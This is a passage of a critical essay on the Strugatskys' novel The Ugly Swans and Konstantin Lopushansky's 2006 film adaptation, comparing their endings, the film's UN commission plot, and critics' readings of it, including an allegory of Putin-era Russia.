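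Baselica reads the last chapter as hopeful. She sees a return to something like Eden and a second chance for those willing to found a new civilisation. She admits that the chapter is ambiguous, since the slimies are missing, the landscape is nearly deserted, and the whole thing may be a vision, or a happiness that Banev can only visit. The philosopher Vyacheslav Serbinenko, whom she cites, was much harsher in 1989, finding in the novel a utopian dream of a future that has lost every human trait and in which mankind is an unpleasant obstacle. That fairly describes Zurzmansor's remarks about people who are mostly reflexes, but it fits the last chapter less well, because Irma seems more human there than anywhere earlier in the novel.

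The novel's epigraph, two tercets about sinners lying in endless rain in Dante's *Inferno*, could support either side. The sinners will never reach true perfection, but they can expect to come nearer to it than they are now. This sounds encouraging on its own, but Virgil has just explained to Dante that the more perfect a thing is, the more keenly it feels pain as well as pleasure, so the sinners will also suffer more.

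The SF Encyclopedia says only that the children's future may "(possibly)" be bright. Suvin uses the same phrase in a passage he added in 1990, where he also calls the novel's weather a "highly dubious harbinger" of a new world. Both also mistakenly place the fog over Moscow, so they almost certainly repeat a single sceptical verdict.

Suvin had been more confident in an older part of his chapter, where the children seem to be evolving towards higher intelligence and justice, and the doomed "ugly swans" of the title are our own species. He also praised the book as one of the most courageous confrontations in fiction with the youth movement of the 1960s. The comparison fits the quarrel between the generations, since many parents in those years heard that their wars, careers and governments disgusted their children. It fits the children in the novel less well. Unlike the students who occupied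 their universities in the sixties, Irma and her friends are sober, polite and devoted to their teachers, and they run away from home to study.

### Going back

Banev wags a finger at himself, as if at a child enjoying something too much, and his last thought is that he must not forget to go back.

Loyalty would explain Banev's return. Lola is presumably among the refugees, and he once told the children that it could be an honour to shake a drunkard's hand. The brothers had recently written about a similar choice in *The Snail on the Slope*, where a scientist called Kandid lives among backward villagers in a forest and sides with them against a more advanced civilisation of women that is drowning their villages. Both Suvin and Sobolev plainly think better of him for it. Banev's situation is different, because he has just seen his daughter happy, whereas Kandid has seen the women kill. Banev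 may also have a professional reason to return. He stayed behind to look, and Baselica suggests that he may turn what he saw into a book, for which he would need readers.

Banev may not belong in the new world. Zurzmansor told him that the slimies had no use for him as a supporter, and a world where drink turns into water obviously doesn't suit a drinker like him. Golem's duckling suggests the same conclusion, because it is already beautiful and will not grow into anything else. But Diana is also an adult from the old world, and she becomes "Diana the Joyous" almost as soon as she arrives. If she can change, he probably can as well.

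That may be what worries him. When he tried to picture the children leaving happily, he imagined them never looking back, because they had already forgotten everything. Now he is happy in much the same way, and he tells himself not to forget. He seems to have noticed that people who enter the new world stop thinking about those outside, and he would like to leave before that happens to him, though he does not deny that the new world is good.

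## Lopushansky's 2006 film and its changed ending

In Konstantin Lopushansky's film *The Ugly Swans* (2006), Banev does go back, and he takes the children with him. This turns out very badly for them, and only staying would have been worse.

Lopushansky trained as a violinist before he turned to cinema, and he worked as an assistant on Tarkovsky's *Stalker*. He wrote his first feature, *Dead Man's Letters* (1986), about the survivors of a nuclear war, with Boris Strugatsky and Vyacheslav Rybakov, a Leningrad science-fiction writer and historian of China. Rybakov also wrote *The Ugly Swans* with Lopushansky. According to O'Dell's *Searching for Identity* (2019), a study of Russian science-fiction and fantasy films, the film received state money from Russia and France and support from the Gorbachev Foundation and the environmental organisation Green Cross. Cinando's *The Ugly Swans*, a listing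 for film buyers, puts the budget at one to three million dollars, a small sum for a film that shows a flooded city.

### A UN commission in Tashlinsk

The film takes place in the near future. Banev (Gregory Hlady) is now a sober and respected Russian writer who lives in America. He has joined a UN commission on Tashlinsk, a Russian city that the army has sealed off, but he admits he is really there to save his daughter, here called Ira. She was at a boarding school for gifted children when something happened to the city that nobody can explain. Since then the rain has not stopped, the streets have flooded and a reddish light hangs over everything. The slimies now run the school. Ira's mother, Liudmila, was out of town with her new husband at the time, and the army won't let her back in.

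This removes much of the parents' case against the slimies. In the novel, thousands of parents walk to the colony's fence to get their children back. In the film, the army keeps Liudmila from her daughter, and the girl was already at boarding school, which Lola in the novel only wished for.

Lopushansky and Rybakov borrowed several names from the Strugatskys' other books. TCM's *The Ugly Swans* explains that Banev begins by visiting Dr Pilman, an authority on the closed zone, whose house he has seen in a dream. Pilman is named after the physicist in *Roadside Picnic*, and Gennady Komov, a member of the commission, after a character in the brothers' space novels. Tashlinsk is also the setting of *Burdened with Evil* (1988), in which a teacher defends a commune of outcast young people that the town wants to break up. The film is closer to *Burdened with Evil* than to *Ugly Swans* in making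 the young the weaker side.

Golem has become Dr Golemba, another member of the commission. On the way in, he tells Banev that the UN will soon disband the commission because the Russian army plans to stop the flooding with chemical coagulants. He says the army will evacuate the people but won't let the slimies out, because officially they are a health risk. Pavor, who talked of extermination over drinks in the novel, has become Dr Pavel Sumak, the Russian envoy, and now speaks for a state with the means to carry it out. He tells the commission that the slimies threaten humanity and have infected the children with inhuman ideas, and he demands a vote to destroy the whole zone. Some of his colleagues want him arrested, and Banev suspects that he is only repeating what the generals think.

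A boy, Boria Kunitsa, the film's version of Bol-Kunats, then invites Banev to speak at the school. Golemba and Diana congratulate him and suggest he prepare by listening to the children's own radio programme, which runs day and night. He tunes in and hears them debating human existence. Much of the school scene comes word for word from the novel. Afterwards Banev watches a slimy teach a group of children to levitate. In the street he begs Ira to leave the city with him, and she tells him he has no right to take her.

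The film offers two accounts of the slimies. Sumak says they are townspeople with a genetic disease that appeared a fortnight after the city's unexplained disaster. They went bald and their skin hardened, but their intelligence rose sharply, and he believes they wear masks to hide that they are a new species. Golemba says nobody can catch the disease by physical contact or against their will. A person has to long for it. He repeats "Nuzhna toska", roughly "it takes yearning", though *toska* also suggests a good deal of misery. The film never settles the matter, as *The Ugly Swans story* in Theme Ontology, a catalogue of themes in fiction, also notes.

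If Golemba is right, a quarantine is pointless because it can't keep out a longing. It would also mean that anyone in Tashlinsk could join the successors, a choice Banev doesn't have in the novel, and that the only people left behind in the film would be those who preferred to be.

### The attack and the hospital

In a basement, Diana and Banev find the body of a slimy whom the military police have tortured to death. Diana insists on returning it to the other slimies, who are in a hidden room full of rain and white light. Soon afterwards, an air-raid siren wakes Banev. The army is about to drop its chemicals on the city and has decided not to evacuate the children either.

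Banev steals a car, drives to the school and persuades a slimy called Zinovii that the children must be saved. Zinovii is not surprised that the government wants to exterminate his kind, but he warns Banev that the children can never return to ordinary life: "He who has seen heaven will be changed. Forever." Banev shuts himself in a sealed bunker with the children and recites poetry to them until the end of the attack, which kills all the slimies.

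Some time later he visits Ira in a secret underground psychiatric hospital, where doctors are re-educating the children to fit into society. The staff admit that she is on several narcotics, and she hardly responds to anything. When they ask her to tell her father what she is learning, she describes a television show and a game of guessing which person on it was worst. She says they do this because "we have to like what others like". The hospital is teaching the children the conformity that, in the novel, they left home to avoid.

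Banev storms into the head doctor's office, which is lined with children's skulls, and threatens the hospital with a UN investigation. Another doctor takes him aside and says the staff are doing everything they can. He says that everything in the world causes the children pain, and that Ira is like a flower that cannot take root in foreign soil, but he still hopes the children will adjust.

Then Banev goes to Ira's cell and sits with her in silence. She wipes the condensation from a window, and outside there is a clear, starry sky.

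O'Dell rightly calls this ending ambiguous. The sky has cleared, as it does at the end of the novel, but Ira sees it from a cell. Still, wiping the glass is the only thing she does in the hospital without being told to, so the drugs and the television have evidently not fully subdued her. She still wants to look out, and in this film that may be enough to count as *toska*.

### Successors who can lose

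In the novel, the adults' opinion of their successors makes very little difference, because the slimies take the town when they want it. Banev only has to decide how to behave towards people who have already won. He may owe them fairness, or perhaps his good wishes, even though they don't need either.

In the film, the children depend on the adults' restraint. A commission meets, somebody proposes a vote, and an army has chemicals ready, so in this version the old generation is responsible for what happens to the new one.

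Sumak's case is stronger than his foolish manner suggests. The flooding is real, the slimies have put an energy barrier around their territory, and the commission has failed to find out what they want. If they are growing stronger, people can stop them only while they are still weak, which may be before there is any proof of a threat. O'Dell regards the government's fear of an invasion as unfounded, which seems a little generous to the slimies. But Sumak would have to show that they intend harm and that only killing them would prevent it, and he shows neither. The attack itself counts against him, since the slimies, supposedly the masters of the future, die in it apparently without harming anyone. He could answer that this only proves he acted in time, but the same answer could be used to defend any massacre of people who had not yet done anything.

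The disease does not justify keeping the children in the city, since they don't have it and a few lorries could have taken them out. The army's refusal to evacuate them shows that it is afraid of what they think.

Banev's part is harder to judge. He takes Ira away after she has told him that he has no right to. Almost anyone would say he was right, because a girl about to be gassed needs somebody to get her out, whatever she thinks of him as a father. But not killing them is only the first thing people owe to successors they are able to destroy. The children also need somewhere to live as what they have become, and nobody provides it. The kinder of the two doctors sees that Ira's surroundings are wrong for her, but he keeps trying to change her instead. He might have given the children books, a teacher and one another's company, which is roughly what they had before.

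Zinovii's warning also reflects badly on the slimies. They knew their pupils could never return to ordinary life, but they taught them anyway, in a city surrounded by an army, where they could not protect them. In the novel, the slimies took the same gamble with other people's children, but it succeeded, so the reader is less likely to blame them.

### Whether the children are better

The film's children are clearly cleverer than most of the people who have come to study them, as shown by the radio programme and the arguments Lopushansky kept from the novel. Their levitation shows that they have unusual powers, but not whether they would use them well.

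The children's new lines are weaker. Ira announces that humankind must choose between complete intellectual degradation and an unprecedented evolutionary leap in consciousness, and the children want a profound spiritual and sensual transformation, but they do not explain what anybody would do afterward. The novel's children say little more about their plans, but they do not use such promotional language.

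The change in Banev also makes the children look worse. One child tells him that humankind is "a hysterical, drunk, old man who has gone through hell" and deserves no better. That would have hurt the novel's Banev, who was usually drunk, but the film's Banev has crossed a flooded military zone to find his daughter. O'Dell points out that none of the film's adults drinks heavily or behaves as the novel's adults do, and that the only recognisable villain is the Russian government, which has the army to enforce its will. The children's verdict on mankind therefore seems unjust when they deliver it. It seems much less unjust once the army has poisoned their teachers, but the poisoning is evidence only about the army and doesn't show that its victims are the next stage of humanity.

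Two smaller moments offer better evidence. Ira gives her father a DVD that holds a sort of imprint of her consciousness. The present is odd, but the Irma of the novel's first scene would hardly have thought of giving him one. And Zinovii, who knows that the government plans to kill him, agrees to save the children even though this will send them back to a world he believes they can't live in. He puts their lives ahead of everything the slimies were trying to make of them, a choice the slimies in the novel never face.

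As for the new world, the film can't show that it would have been good, because the army destroys it first.

### Reception

The film competed in June 2006 at Kinotavr, the festival of Russian cinema in Sochi. Kinoafisha's *Sochi Open Russian Film Festival 2006* lists Kirill Serebrennikov's *Playing the Victim* as the main prize winner and gives the award for best music to Andrey Sigle, who composed the score for *The Ugly Swans* and co-produced it. Leslie Felperin reviewed the film for *Variety* the same month, and the London Film Festival showed it in the autumn. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists no cinema admissions for it, probably because nobody reported any. Its database gives the French title as *Les vilains petits canards* ("the ugly ducklings"), which loses the Strugatskys' joke but suits a film in which the children never get the chance to grow up.

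Nearly everyone compares the film with Tarkovsky's *Stalker*. O'Dell says it borrows the closed zone with its own light, the long takes and close-ups, and the water everywhere. But Lopushansky reverses the colour scheme. Tarkovsky shot the ordinary world in brown and his Zone in colour, while Lopushansky's picture turns sepia when Banev crosses into the slimies' territory. An IMDb viewer who knew Lopushansky's earlier films found this one more straightforward, less hypnotic and less like Tarkovsky, but admired the ending and a flooded restaurant that stays open. The schoolchildren reminded the same viewer of *Children of the Damned*, a 1964 British film in which soldiers kill a group of brilliant children in a London church. The Trieste Science+Fiction Festival also advertised the film with the phrase "frighteningly strange generation".

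O'Dell reads the film as an allegory of Russia under Vladimir Putin. The strange event in Tashlinsk stands for the freedoms of the late 1980s and 1990s, the children for those who grew up with them, and the chemical attack for the state's return to its old habits. The general idea is persuasive, and the hospital supports it, since the Soviet authorities locked dissidents up in psychiatric wards. But he also draws parallels with the murder of the journalist Anna Politkovskaya in October 2006 and Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, both of which happened after the film was finished. Russian audiences may have thought first of the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, when the authorities pumped in gas to subdue the hostage-takers and killed more than a hundred hostages.

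O'Dell thinks the film clearly favors the children and intellectuals in general. Gateway to Russia's *7 screen adaptations of Soviet science fiction writers Arkady & Boris Strugatsky* says it leaves viewers to decide whether the children or the adults are right. Soldiers gas a school and doctors drug the survivors, which makes it hard to doubt that the adults behave worse, but a viewer can condemn these acts and still not want to live in a world run by Ira and her friends.
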